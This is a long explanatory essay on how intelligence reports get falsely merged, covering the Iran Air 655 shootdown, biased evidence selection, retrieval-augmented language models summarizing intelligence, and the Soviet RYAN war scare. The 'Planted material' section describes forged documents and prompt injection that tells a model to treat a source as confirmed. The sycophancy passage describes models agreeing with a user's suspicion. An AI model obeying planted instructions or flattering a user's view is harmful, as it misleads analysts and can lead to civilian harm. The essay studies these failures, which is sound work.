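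The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that merges radar data with transponder replies and tracks from other ships. Rear Admiral William Fogarty (1988), in *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655*, compared the crew's testimony with the system's data tapes. The tapes show the airliner climbing steadily, staying inside its air corridor, and replying only in Mode III, a transponder mode that civilian aircraft use. Iranian military aircraft could also reply in Mode II, but Airbus had never supplied the equipment for that mode.

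Yet soon after take-off an operator's indicator showed a Mode II reply with the code 1100, which American intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The indicator accepted replies from a distance the operator set by hand, called the range gate. He had set it over the Bandar Abbas area, and it did not follow the airliner out to sea. Atmospheric conditions that day also carried signals unusually far. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement of the inquiry that the system might have picked up another aircraft. General George Crist of Central Command thought the reply could plausibly have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, although nobody could verify the source.

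If that is right, the signal was real and was good evidence that an F-14 was in the area. The mistake was to attribute it to the airliner. The signal was about equally likely whether or not the airliner was an F-14, so its likelihood ratio for that question was close to 1.

The operator then announced a possible F-14, a colleague put "F-14" beside the track on the large screen, and the ship reported an inbound F-14 to headquarters, which had no time to check. Soon many people were calling the plane an F-14, largely because of one reply. Crowe noticed something similar in later reports that the aircraft was descending. Three other crew members supported the man who made them, but it was unclear whether they had reached that conclusion independently.

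The crew's starting assumption also favoured an enemy. Standing guidance required ships to identify every track from Iran as "unknown assumed enemy". The inquiry lists six scheduled civilian departure times from Bandar Abbas for that day and one F-14 patrol on each of the previous eight days, so an unidentified plane from that airport was more often an airliner. The gunboat battle made a military flight more likely than usual, and the airliner had left 27 minutes late, which made it harder to match to the timetable. Crowe argued that the F-14 label was not critical because the captain would have had to treat the plane as a possible attacker anyway. That argument concerns how much the starting assumption mattered, and Crist ordered a correction to the guidance.

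A reused track number may have caused a second association error. The Vincennes first numbered the airliner 4474. A nearby frigate, USS Sides, had numbered it 4131, and about a minute after take-off Aegis correctly merged the two tracks and kept 4131. About three minutes later, a British ship's data link used 4474 for an American strike jet more than 100 miles away. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the captain of the Vincennes, Will Rogers, then asked about 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the strike jet.

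Fogarty's timeline includes the change of number, its reuse, and an operator on the Vincennes calling up the new 4474 for five seconds, but not the captain's question. Some of the recorded figures do fit the story. The friendly jet was flying at 448 knots and the airliner at about 380, and two crew members remembered speeds of 445 and 450 knots for the plane they thought was attacking. This is some evidence for the story, though memories of those minutes were poor in many other respects.

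The inquiry put much more weight on crew error. The main source of the reports that the airliner was descending was the tactical information coordinator, whose own display would have shown it climbing. Medical experts suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person under stress who is already sure of the situation misperceives data that do not fit. The captain's chief adviser on air defence passed on the reports without looking at the console in front of him. He later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that the inquiry faulted an officer for failing to verify what he told the captain.

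The reused number could explain one wrong answer, but it does not easily explain why the coordinator kept reporting a descent, at several distances, while he was following the correct track. Crew error is therefore better supported as the main cause of those reports, though the track number may have contributed. Crist thought that the last false report of a descent "may have been pivotal", while Crowe doubted that it would have settled the decision either way. Several crew members believed that the ship's signals intelligence room had announced F-14s, but the staff there denied it.

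Crowe concluded that Aegis had "performed as designed" and that its sensor data were accurate, but the design could still be at fault. The large screen could not show altitude in real time, so a busy officer had to look elsewhere to learn whether a plane was climbing. Crowe recommended better displays, and the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Pentagon planned to change them. Before the inquiry was complete, Crowe had also publicly repeated the crew's account that the plane was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal corridor. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported that the inquiry contradicted him on each point.

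The Sides had a separate view of the same aircraft. Its captain judged the aircraft harmless, and the Naval History and Heritage Command says he concluded it was an airliner. He did not share this assessment because he assumed that the more advanced radar on the Vincennes gave its crew a better picture.

### True reports, selected for agreement

Confidence can also be too high simply because someone looked for supporting reports, even when every report is true, independent and about the right unit.

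Suppose there are ten indicators for a brigade. As before, each appears 50% of the time before an attack and 10% of the time otherwise. An officer asks for indicators that the brigade is about to attack, and a search returns three. Multiplying their likelihood ratios gives 125, which again puts the probability of attack at 56%. But the search also covered the other seven indicators and found none of them. Each absence is evidence against an attack, with a likelihood ratio of 50/90, or about 0.56, because an indicator is less likely to be missing before an attack. Including all seven absences reduces the combined ratio from 125 to about 2 and the probability of attack to 2%.

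All three reports in this example are accurate, so checking their facts would not reveal the problem. A reviewer would have to ask what else the search had covered. The correction also depends on whether the area was actually searched, because not finding a field hospital means little if clouds hid the whole area.

The same problem arises in choosing which brigade to look at. In a week with no attack coming, a single brigade has about a 7% chance of showing at least three of the ten signs, so an analyst who watches one brigade will seldom see that many. If a program monitors twenty brigades and displays only the most suspicious one, its users will see at least three signs in about three quiet weeks out of four. Wider coverage is a good reason to automate, but it also means that a cluster of three signs should alarm people less than it did when an analyst had to choose one brigade to watch.

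Analysts also select evidence when they judge which reports are reliable, and Zlotnick warns that such a judgment can easily be a disguised opinion about the conclusion. Someone who thinks an attack is coming will tend to trust the reports that support it, and those reports then seem to confirm the attack. He calls this "a circular rut" and says no mathematics can get the analyst out of it. Writing the reports up as a story may raise confidence further. According to *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, a chapter by the CIA's Richards Heuer, constructing a detailed scenario makes an event easier to imagine and so raises its perceived probability. Each added detail should lower that probability, because a crossing by the 4th Brigade on ferries this week cannot be more likely than a crossing of any kind.

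## What language models add and remove when they merge reports

An intelligence archive is too large for a language model to read in full for every question, so engineers usually use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program picks out documents that look relevant and the model writes an answer from them. RAG has four steps: retrieving the documents, fitting them into the prompt (the text the model receives), generating the assessment and attaching citations. False integration can arise at each step, even when every document is genuine.

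Armed forces already use AI summaries in operations. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says*, which relays an interview by the news site DefenseScoop, describes two tools that US Transportation Command built inside Maven during the war. One collects State Department cables and summarizes those that may affect the command's work, such as cables about overflight restrictions. The other summarizes the previous 24 hours for the commander in about 15 seconds, which used to take four or five hours of staff time. These figures come from an official, DefenseScoop did not report verifying them, and they cover speed, not accuracy. In an interview in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, a journalist says that Maven also used Claude, Anthropic's language model, in the Iran campaign.

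### Retrieving the documents

Before anyone asks a question, software cuts every document into passages and converts each passage into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Passages on similar subjects get similar numbers. The program then converts the user's question q in the same way and compares it with each passage d, usually by cosine similarity:

similarity = (q · d) ÷ (|q| × |d|)

Here q · d means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results, and |q| and |d| are the lengths of the lists when treated as arrows in space. A score near 1 indicates closely related text, and a score near 0 indicates unrelated text. The program passes on the highest-scoring texts, perhaps ten or twenty.

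The score measures how closely a passage resembles the question, not the likelihood ratio, which is how much the passage should change anyone's mind. Suppose an officer asks whether the 4th Brigade, from the invented example, is preparing to cross the strait. Passages about the brigade, its preparations and the strait will score highest. The calendar that explains the fuel trucks may read only "annual logistics exercise, second week of May, units as last year". That is some of the best evidence against an attack, but it barely resembles the question. The report that the landing craft are in dry dock may score little higher, because it is about shipyard maintenance.

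Retrieval can make balanced evidence lopsided. Suppose an archive holds ten passages that point to an attack and ten that point away from it. If the search finds 80% of the first group but only 40% of the second, the model receives eight passages that point to an attack and four that point away. The prompt doesn't show that six more contrary passages exist, so even a model that read the passages perfectly would lean towards expecting an attack.

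Security rules can have the same effect, since a system that enforces clearances will leave out reports the user is not cleared to see. The user would need to know that something is missing, but the rules may also forbid disclosing that.

Engineers can reduce the problem by running several searches, including some for innocent explanations such as exercises and maintenance. Many newer products have the model generate its own follow-up searches, which companies sell as "deep research". The New Republic reports that Hegseth promoted GenAI.mil partly as a way to "conduct deep research". Repeated searching helps if the model also searches for evidence against its initial interpretation, but if it only follows up the first alarming result, it will collect more results like it.

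### Fitting them into the prompt

Cutting documents into passages can separate a claim from a warning about its source. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) used passages of up to 100 words. An agent's report might open with a warning that the source has only second-hand access and has been wrong before, then mention the ferries 300 words later. A search about ferries retrieves the later passage, so the model receives the claim without the warning. Engineers can prevent this by attaching the description of the source to every passage, though this takes up some space.

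Space also runs short when the archive contains many copies of one story. If eight of the ten retrieved passages are versions of the same press report, only two are left for everything else. Removing duplicates is easy when the wording matches but much harder when each agency has rewritten the story.

The model may also overlook a passage it has received. Wang and colleagues cite earlier research showing that models can miss information because of its position in a long prompt or because few other passages repeat it. A lone contrary report is at particular risk of being missed.

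When there are too many documents for one prompt, software can summarize them in batches and then summarize the summaries. Each round can drop a qualification. If each round has an 80% chance of keeping the word "reportedly", the word remains after three rounds only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). Recent models accept much longer prompts, so engineers need fewer rounds.

### Writing the assessment

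A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each as a likely continuation of the prompt and the text so far. This produces fluent paragraphs, which need connecting words such as "after", "as part of" and "in support of". In an assessment, these words are claims about how events are related. For example, "The navy has requisitioned ferries in support of the brigade" links two events that separate sources reported.

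The model's training probably makes such connections more likely. People write about fuel trucks, cancelled leave and ferries together mostly when all three were part of one operation, and rarely when they had separate, routine causes. A model trained on these accounts is therefore more likely to continue with a single operation than with three unrelated events.

The best measurements of what models change when they summarize come from science and medicine. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the originals, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They looked for three ways in which a summary can make a claim broader than its source:

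- It drops the quantity, so that a result about some patients becomes a result about patients in general.
- It changes the past tense to the present, so that what happened in one trial becomes what happens.
- It turns a description into a recommendation.

All three changes have close parallels in warning. "Two of the brigade's five battalions have loaded fuel" can become "the brigade has loaded fuel", and an observation about a port can become advice to put the fleet to sea. Changing the tense probably matters more in warning than in medicine. A commander who reads on Thursday that "the ferries are at the naval pier" could give different orders from one who reads that "the ferries were at the naval pier on Monday".

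Across all the abstracts, the models' summaries had twice the originals' odds of containing such a broad claim. The table shows the results for 100 medical abstracts, 20 of which already contained one.

| Model | Summaries with a broad claim, plain request | Summaries with a broad claim, when told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
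| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| Claude 2 | 19 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |

Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies made the problem worse in five of the six tested with and without that instruction. It nearly doubled the number of broad claims from DeepSeek. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. An intelligence office therefore can't assume that adding "be accurate" to a prompt will help without testing it on the model it uses.

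Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tended to do worse than older ones. The table only partly supports this, because ChatGPT-4.5 did better than the two OpenAI models before it. The researchers also tested many of the newer models through their public websites, where they could not control temperature, a setting that governs how random the output is. A temperature of 0 cut the odds of a broad claim by 76% compared with 0.7. But they tested both LLaMA models at 0.7, and the figure still rose from 51 for the older model to 89 for the newer one.

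For the 100 full articles, the study also compared summaries by versions of GPT-4, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with summaries that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad claim compared with the experts' summaries, which did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect. Experts are a more useful comparison for intelligence than average readers, because all-source analysts also summarize for a living.

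The researchers checked the form of each claim but did not judge whether the evidence justified it, so some of the broader claims may well be true. They also did not count lost hedges such as "possibly" or "according to one source". The results show that models often broaden a claim when asked only for a summary, an error similar to the one in the 4th Brigade example. Summarizing was also a simpler task than fusion, since each summary had a single source. Peters and Chin-Yee cite a test that found misrepresentations in 15% of news summaries by GPT models, 27% of those by Microsoft's Copilot and 34% of those by Google's Gemini.

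### When the documents conflict

When a model merges several sources, it also has to handle disagreement between them. Wang and colleagues built a test of 500 questions, each with about five or six short documents. Many of the questions were ambiguous. For a question about when Michael Jordan was born, the documents covered both the basketball player (1963) and a professor of the same name (1956). A good answer gives both dates and explains that they belong to different people. In some documents, the researchers replaced the correct name or date with a plausible wrong one. Other documents were irrelevant.

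The researchers counted a response as correct only if it included every valid answer and no false ones. They compared a model answering without documents, a model with all the documents in one prompt, and their own method, which gives each document to a separate copy of the model and has the copies debate.

| Model | From memory | All documents in one prompt | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5.8% | 32.6% | 34.4% |
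| Qwen2.5 72B | 4.2% | 20.6% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.5% | 25.0% | 28.0% |

Retrieval clearly helped, but no method was right much more than a third of the time. The scoring counts a response with two of three valid answers as wrong. That strict standard may be fair for a warning officer, because the missing answer could be the harmless explanation.

In one of two follow-up experiments with Llama 3.3, the researchers asked 200 questions that each had two valid answers and supplied only true, relevant documents. One document supported the first answer, and one, two or three supported the second. When the model received all the documents in one prompt, its accuracy fell by up to 8% as the number supporting the second answer grew. The researchers attribute this to the model leaving out the answer with less support. The documents gave no reason to omit it, since both answers were correct and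 referred to different people.

When reports conflict, following the majority is often sensible. If three independent agencies report that a bridge is standing and one reports that it is down, it is probably standing. The mistake in this experiment was to treat two compatible facts as contradictory and keep the more common one. An intelligence system could make the same mistake with two men who share a name or two units that share a number. It could also discard a true report of an exercise because more reports described the movements that were part of it. The reader would receive one clear account, with no sign that the model had chosen between reports.

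Retrieval can also make answers worse. On a separate test in which each question had one right answer and the documents included false ones, GPT-4o-mini got 31% right from memory and 21% with the documents in its prompt. Qwen2.5 improved from 26% to 39%, so the effect depends on the model. A model can answer some questions from memory, such as when a basketball player was born, but not questions about what a foreign brigade did yesterday.

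Debate among copies of the model works by protecting the lone document, because each copy first answers from its own document without seeing the others. Another copy then summarizes the answers, and the copies may revise them for up to three rounds. On the test with one right answer, Llama's accuracy was 43% with debate and 27% with everything in one prompt. The summarizing copy made the answers more precise but slightly less complete. Wang and colleagues defend this trade-off on the grounds that including a false answer can do more harm than omitting a true one. That is reasonable for a search engine, but it applies less easily to warning, where an omission can mean a missed attack.

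A later experiment suggests that the benefits may be fragile. *X-MADAM-RAG* (2026) adapts the test to conflicting documents in Chinese and English, a mix that an intelligence service might face. Its method extracts the claim in each document, groups matching claims by fixed rules and then combines them. It beat a single prompt at first, but the documents followed such regular patterns that a simple program with hand-written rules scored perfectly on the same test. When the researchers made the wording more natural, their method did worse than a single prompt. A version with privileged access to the right information still scored perfectly, which suggests that the combining step was sound and the failures came from extracting claims from ordinary prose. Intelligence reports are mostly ordinary prose, so a contractor who demonstrates a fusion tool on tidy sample reports may be showing how it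 performs on a much easier task.

### Attaching citations

Citations should let a reader trace each statement back to a report. In some systems, the model writes citations as it generates the text. Other systems search for the passage that best matches each sentence after the text is finished. Searching afterwards is risky because the software looks only for something to support a sentence that is already written.

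Either method can produce real citations for a false connection. The sentence "The 4th Brigade has fuelled its vehicles and cancelled leave" could cite both the satellite photograph and the intercepted call, though neither is evidence that the officer belongs to the brigade. A program that checks citations by comparing the sentence with its sources might well approve it, because the sources contain nearly everything in it except that link.

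To catch the error, a checker has to treat the link as a separate claim and ask which report supports it. Wang and colleagues scored only the answers, and Peters and Chin-Yee studied summaries without references, so neither experiment shows how often such citations fail. A reference can also lead to an earlier AI summary instead of an original report, which makes it no clearer where the claim came from.

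### Fifteen thousand reasons to suspect a house

The experiments so far used fairly neutral questions, but an officer with a suspicion may ask the system to support it. Andrew Moore, a former Google executive and university dean, has given an example of what could happen. He became Central Command's first AI adviser in April 2023, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. Central Command Hires Former Google AI Cloud Director Dr. Andrew Moore* (2023).

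In Moore's example, someone in the military suspects a house in a civilian area and thinks a black pickup parked nearby may be connected with military activity. He asks an AI system to find evidence for this idea instead of testing it. Within seconds the system returns 15,000 items that appear to support it, but the house may still be the wrong one.

The source for this example is Young Journalists Club's *هشدار سنتکام نشان میدهد خطر هوش مصنوعی، ساخت مدارک سفارشی برای فرضیات*, an Iranian article that relays the Fars news agency's account of an interview with Moore. The article is openly hostile to the US military, and Moore's own wording may have been different. The figure of 15,000 is hypothetical and did not come from a test. Moore does not oppose military AI, and had told Congress that the Pentagon lacked urgency in adopting it, according to Breaking Defense's *CENTCOM hires former Google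 Cloud exec as first-ever AI, robotics advisor* (2023). He had also founded a start-up, Lovelace AI, so he may have a commercial interest in which tools militaries buy.

The example is easy to believe because a large archive contains thousands of matches for almost anything. Suppose a city's traffic cameras record a million vehicles a day, and 1% of them are black pickups. A search covering a day and a half would return 15,000 sightings, regardless of who lived in the house. As Young Journalists Club points out, the items may also share one original source or depend on each other.

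An analyst could test the result by running the same search on other houses. If an ordinary house two streets away returns 14,000 items, the 15,000 from the suspected house provide almost no evidence about it, and their combined likelihood ratio is close to 1. If comparable houses return a dozen each, the difference deserves attention, although the suspected house may be beside a busy road.

This error can occur even when the system invents nothing and follows its instructions, because the user asked for supporting evidence and received it. Ordinary search engines have the same weakness, but they return a list of results. A language model can turn that list into a few paragraphs of argument, which look much more like the outcome of an investigation.

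Models may also lean towards the user's view when asked for an honest opinion, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. One likely cause is that developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. An officer who writes "I think this house is a command post, what do you make of it?" may therefore get a different assessment from one who asks what is known about the house. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book on Maven, said in an interview item on longform.social that "the US military is aware" of the models' susceptibility to sycophancy. She did not say how often it affects military assessments. Nobody has published the exact question the analyst asked about the Chinese ship in 2026, so it is impossible to tell whether the wording contributed to that error.

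An officer can partly correct for this by also asking for the strongest evidence that the house is an ordinary home and comparing the two answers. But if the system produces a persuasive case for both conclusions, its answers give the officer no reason to prefer either, and the officer still has to examine the evidence behind both.

### Planted material

An adversary can supply the matching items deliberately. In 1944 the Allies used dummy equipment, false radio traffic and double agents to persuade German intelligence that a large army in south-east England would land near Calais. The deceivers made each channel support the others because they expected German analysts to combine them. Fusion by people or machines makes this kind of deception possible.

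Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target* argues that military AI systems will attract such attacks because armed forces value these systems. AI can also mass-produce the false material, including synthetic images and forged documents. Systems generally work better with more data, so militaries have a reason to mix their own intelligence with commercial and public sources. But an adversary can tamper with public sources far more easily than with a satellite feed.

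A forger who knows what analysts look for can write documents that a search program will rank highly, as companies do with web pages. To cause a false alarm, the forger might plant a hospital order or a soldier's complaint about cancelled leave, each naming the right brigade. To hide a surprise attack, the forger could flood the same channels with news of a routine exercise. The forger can also hide instructions to the model in a document, such as an order to treat a certain source as confirmed. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Older deceptions had no real equivalent, because a human analyst who found such an instruction in a captured letter would become suspicious.

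A few false documents can be enough to make a language model's answers less accurate. In one experiment, Wang and colleagues took 200 questions with two correct answers, each backed by one document, and added one to three documents that promoted the same wrong answer. When the model received all the documents in one prompt, accuracy fell by 46%. It fell by the same amount with Astute RAG, an existing method that groups documents by agreement and picks the most reliable group. The debate method also lost accuracy but remained more accurate than both. The false documents made up a large share of a very small collection. In a real archive, a forger would need to get several of them into the top ten or twenty search results, which is still much easier than outnumbering the true reports in the whole archive.

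Wider collection can also work against a deceiver. An order to set up a field hospital is easy to forge, but a satellite should be able to see the tents of a real one. If the system searches for the tents and reports that they are missing, the forged order becomes evidence of deception. This works only if someone asks for contrary evidence, and retrieval by similarity is poor at detecting that something is absent.

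Homeland Security Newswire warns that a government that meant only to fool a targeting system could unintentionally cause civilian harm or escalation. Suppose a country plants signs of a larger force to deter its neighbour. If the neighbour's software merges those signs into a warning of imminent attack, the neighbour may strike first.

Keith Alexander, a former director of the US National Security Agency, predicted that developers would eventually get rid of hallucinations but said that bad data would always be a problem. He was speaking at an event held by the data company Cloudera in October 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Former NSA Director*. He wants trained people to question the results. The two problems he named don't include false integration, which can occur even when none of the documents is hallucinated or bad.

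### Intelligence work and newer models

None of these experiments used intelligence reports. Peters and Chin-Yee used scientific and medical texts, and Wang and colleagues used general questions whose answers anyone can look up. The evidence from intelligence work is mainly press accounts, such as CNN's report on the ship.

Intelligence reports are probably harder for the models to merge than medical abstracts in some respects. In an abstract, researchers have already explained how the parts fit together, whereas an intercepted call may be half a conversation between unidentified people. Intelligence is also more likely to contain deliberate deception. However, intelligence services have standard terms for probability and grades for the reliability of sources. Software could keep these in the final text, or block any sentence that had lost them. The experiments did not test whether such rules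 work.

The models are also old for this field. Peters and Chin-Yee finished testing in March 2025, and Wang and colleagues used open models and a small OpenAI model from 2024. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, describe continued improvement, especially in mathematics, coding and working autonomously. They also call performance "jagged", because leading systems still fail at some tasks that seem simple, such as counting objects in an image and recovering from basic errors in a long series of steps. A fusion system might need to do both. A model from late 2026 may make fewer mistakes than ChatGPT-4o did, but the decline from LLaMA 2 to LLaMA 3.3 is a reason to measure each new model before assuming so.

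Better models can fix only some of these errors. A more capable model may detect that the officer on the telephone never names his unit, or keep the word "reportedly" through several rounds of summary. It cannot use an exercise calendar that the search program failed to retrieve, unless it searches for one itself. It also cannot restore a warning about a source if the software cut off that warning before putting the passage in the prompt.

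Intelligence services could measure false integration without using classified information. Analysts could write several hundred small sets of invented reports, some describing one operation and others describing unrelated events that happen to look similar. They would count how often a system joined the unrelated events and how often it missed the operation. Unlike Pearl Harbor or September 11, invented cases would not already be in the models' training text. The reports would need to be as untidy as real ones, since the method in *X-MADAM-RAG* did well only when its documents followed a pattern.

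## The Soviet RYAN programme and the war scare of 1983

Governments tried to automate the fusion of warning indicators long before language models existed. In the 1970s the KGB, the main Soviet intelligence and security service, set out to build a computer model that would show when the Soviet Union had become weak enough to tempt the United States into a nuclear attack. In 1981 it also made looking for signs of such an attack the top priority for its officers abroad. Soviet officials called the effort RYAN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack", or VRYAN, which adds the word for "surprise".

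The two fullest accounts disagree about how much RYAN mattered. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1990), in *The Soviet "War Scare"*, concluded that key Soviet leaders really did fear an American first strike. The board had read hundreds of documents and interviewed more than 75 American and British officials. The US government declassified its report in 2015 but still withholds many passages. Simon Miles (2020), working mainly from East German, Czechoslovak and some Soviet records, argues in *The War Scare That Wasn't* that RYAN was still a research project in 1983 and that Soviet leaders never thought an attack was imminent.

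Both accounts describe a Soviet government with reasons to worry. Senior commanders remembered Germany's surprise attack of 1941, and NATO was about to deploy American Pershing II missiles in West Germany. The Soviets calculated that these missiles would cut the warning of a strike on Moscow to about eight minutes, but they assumed a range of 2,500 km. The actual range was 1,800 km, too short to reach Moscow from the planned bases.

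### What KGB stations had to watch

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of KGB officers that the new Reagan administration was actively preparing for war and might strike first. He ordered a special KGB institute to have instructions ready for stations abroad by November. The institute's staff asked for more time but did not get it. According to the Advisory Board, some officers in the field thought the instructions were badly conceived because they had been rushed.

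Miles describes the kinds of signs that RYAN covered. The last column below adds an ordinary cause for each.

| Category | Signs of preparation for war | A possible ordinary cause |
|---|---|---|
| Political | Unusually full car parks at government buildings; officials leaving a dinner abruptly and together | A budget crisis |
| Military | Protective suits for troops; more maintenance of nuclear missiles | An exercise |
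| Intelligence | Embassies destroying documents in bulk; tighter travel limits on Warsaw Pact diplomats | A spy scandal |
| Civil defence | Large blood drives; museums closing to move their collections | A hurricane |
| Economic | Large transfers to Swiss banks; mass slaughter of livestock | A tax change; cattle disease |

Miles took these signs from an East German document of November 1984, so stations may not have had all of them a year earlier. The Advisory Board adds that the KGB wanted reports on the movement of gold, expensive jewellery and rare paintings in the United States.

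A government that expected nuclear war might well stock up on blood and move its paintings, but governments and museums also do these things in peacetime, so most of the signs on the list have a likelihood ratio not far above 1. With a long list of weak signs, it is also almost certain that some will appear. According to Miles, the KGB and its allies settled on the final list of 292 signs only in 1986. If each sign had a 2% chance of appearing in any given fortnight for reasons unrelated to war, a station that could watch all 292 would see about six in a typical fortnight. If the signs were also independent, fewer than 3 fortnights in 1,000 would pass without one.

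### Why officers sent reports they did not believe

In February 1983 Moscow sent the KGB's London station and others in NATO countries a standing order to detect preparations for a nuclear attack. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer secretly working for British intelligence, later smuggled out a collection of such instructions and published it with the historian Christopher Andrew. Moscow estimated that 7 to 10 days would pass between NATO's preliminary decision to attack and the strike. It wanted a report every two weeks, even if there was nothing new. The Advisory Board notes that the KGB had never before required its stations to report that they had found nothing.

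Asking for negative reports was sensible because, as the example of the brigade with ten indicators showed, the absence of expected signs is also evidence. But this works only if an officer can write "nothing to report" without seeming lazy or blind, which was difficult once Moscow had announced that the Americans were preparing for war.

None of the London officers who handled political reporting for RYAN believed an attack was close. Two of them complained to the head of the station that Moscow was mistaken. They thought the station was partly to blame because it had sent alarmist reports on Western military preparations to satisfy demand. Gordievsky, whom Miles quotes, later wrote that stations "were required to report alarming information even if they themselves were skeptical of it".

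Suppose an officer in London reads about a blood drive in the newspaper. He thinks nothing of it, but blood drives are on the list, so he sends a report. An analyst in Moscow receives it along with similar reports from Bonn and Brussels. It appears to the analyst that experienced officers in three capitals thought blood drives worth reporting, although none of them did. The reports would have arrived whether or not an attack was coming, so together they have a likelihood ratio close to 1. If the analyst takes them as confirmation, Moscow asks for more such reports, and the stations send them.

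The Advisory Board described this as a "self-reinforcing cycle" of anxiety and reporting. Moscow added further requirements in August 1983, some of them quite specific. It had also pressed the Czechoslovak service to collect the same material. A matching report from Prague was therefore a poor check on one from London, because both officers were answering the same questions from Moscow.

The evidence is better for the London half of this cycle than for the Moscow half. Gordievsky saw how his own station wrote its reports, but learned how Moscow read them partly from visiting colleagues. It might have helped to ask officers to state on each report whether they believed it, though officers afraid to send an empty report might also have been afraid to answer honestly.

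### The computer model

The Advisory Board gives the most detailed public description of the RYAN computer model, much of it based on sources that remain secret. In the late 1970s, the KGB reportedly told the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, that it could no longer assess the balance with the United States without a computer. The Politburo agreed, and the model began running in 1979.

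The model had a database of 40,000 weighted elements covering military, political and economic strength. Specialists reportedly chose factors they thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees entered new data, and the state planning agency supplied secret figures on the budget, the labour force, natural resources and currency reserves. The program expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power.

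| Soviet score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 70 | A desirable margin of safety |
| 60 | Safe against an American first strike |
| 45 | The score the model reportedly gave in 1984 |
| 40 | The critical threshold |

If the score fell below 40, the KGB and the military leadership would tell the political leaders that they could not guarantee the country's security. The declassified text also contains a claim that the Soviet Union would attack first within a few weeks of the score falling that low. Censors removed the words just before this claim, so it is unclear who made it or how confidently.

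The weights have not been published, but a model with only two elements shows how much they matter. Suppose the Soviet Union scores 100 for missiles, level with the United States, and 30 for its economy. If the two count equally, the total is 65, which is safe. If the economy counts for 80%, the total is 44. If it counts for 90%, the total falls to 37, low enough for the generals to warn the Politburo, even though only the weights have changed. Weights drawn from the Second World War would probably favour the economy, since production mattered greatly in a war that lasted six years. Production would matter much less in a nuclear exchange, which might last only a few hours.

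A second problem was that the analysts inferred danger from Soviet weakness. They assumed that the United States might attack once it had decisive superiority. The model could measure superiority, but it could not test that assumption. Soviet factories would have fallen behind whether or not anyone in Washington wanted a war, so their decline was hardly evidence of American intentions. A low score could show that an attack would be more likely to succeed, but people who already accepted the assumption could easily read it as a sign that an attack was coming.

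The model may have been right about Soviet vulnerability. American analysts later ran simulations meant to approximate the model. Partly because of these simulations, the Advisory Board believed that after a surprise attack Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads their war plans required.

### Did the score influence anyone?

The model reportedly produced a report for the Politburo every month. The Advisory Board suspected that these reports influenced the leadership, because nearly all the top leaders had trained as engineers and might trust a number that looked scientific. But it wrote that the extent of the model's influence "is not clear", and it found no evidence that the Politburo had made contingency plans based on the scores. The model was apparently not connected to any military plan. An American intelligence estimate of 1988 called it only possible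 that the results had added to the sense of urgency at KGB headquarters.

Miles doubts that the system was ready to influence anyone. In his account, the KGB ran RYAN from a research institute, and the services were still arguing about which indicators to include. Vladimir Kryuchkov, the head of KGB foreign intelligence, told East German colleagues in October 1983 that "the central and fundamental decisions have yet to be taken". Markus Wolf, who ran East Germany's foreign intelligence service, considered RYAN a waste of time. Even Gordievsky said Soviet intelligence professionals did not take it seriously.

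A model that went into use in 1979 is hard to reconcile with one whose designers had yet to make the fundamental decisions in 1983, but the two may have been different systems. The board describes a program that scored the overall balance of power and says that RYAN took on a "new dimension" in 1981, when the KGB began collecting signs of an attack. Miles's documents mostly concern a system for analysing those signs. The KGB could have had a working scoring program and an unfinished indicator system under the same name, although neither source gives this explanation.

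No known Soviet decision can be traced to the computer. The reported score of 45 dates from 1984, so it cannot explain how anyone behaved in November 1983.

### Able Archer 83

By then relations between the superpowers were very poor. The Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, killing all 269 people aboard, and the United States had invaded Grenada in October. From 7 to 11 November, NATO held Able Archer 83, an annual exercise in which its headquarters practised the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons.

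In February, Moscow had told KGB stations that nuclear consultations within NATO were probably one of the stages of immediate preparation for an attack, and Able Archer rehearsed such consultations. Signs of preparation during an exercise are weak evidence of an attack, but an exercise can also serve as cover for one. Soviet planners knew this because they had used an exercise that way before sending troops into Czechoslovakia in 1968.

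According to the Advisory Board, the 1983 version had some new features. NATO tested a new procedure for sending release orders, and its forces moved on paper from normal readiness through several stages to general alert, where they had started in earlier years. The board also heard that some American aircraft had taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

The Soviet reaction was much larger than in earlier years. The board lists these measures among others:

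- Air units suspended all flights from 4 to 10 November, except for intelligence flights, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat.
- Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage sites to the units that would use them.
- Some units went on 30-minute readiness around the clock.
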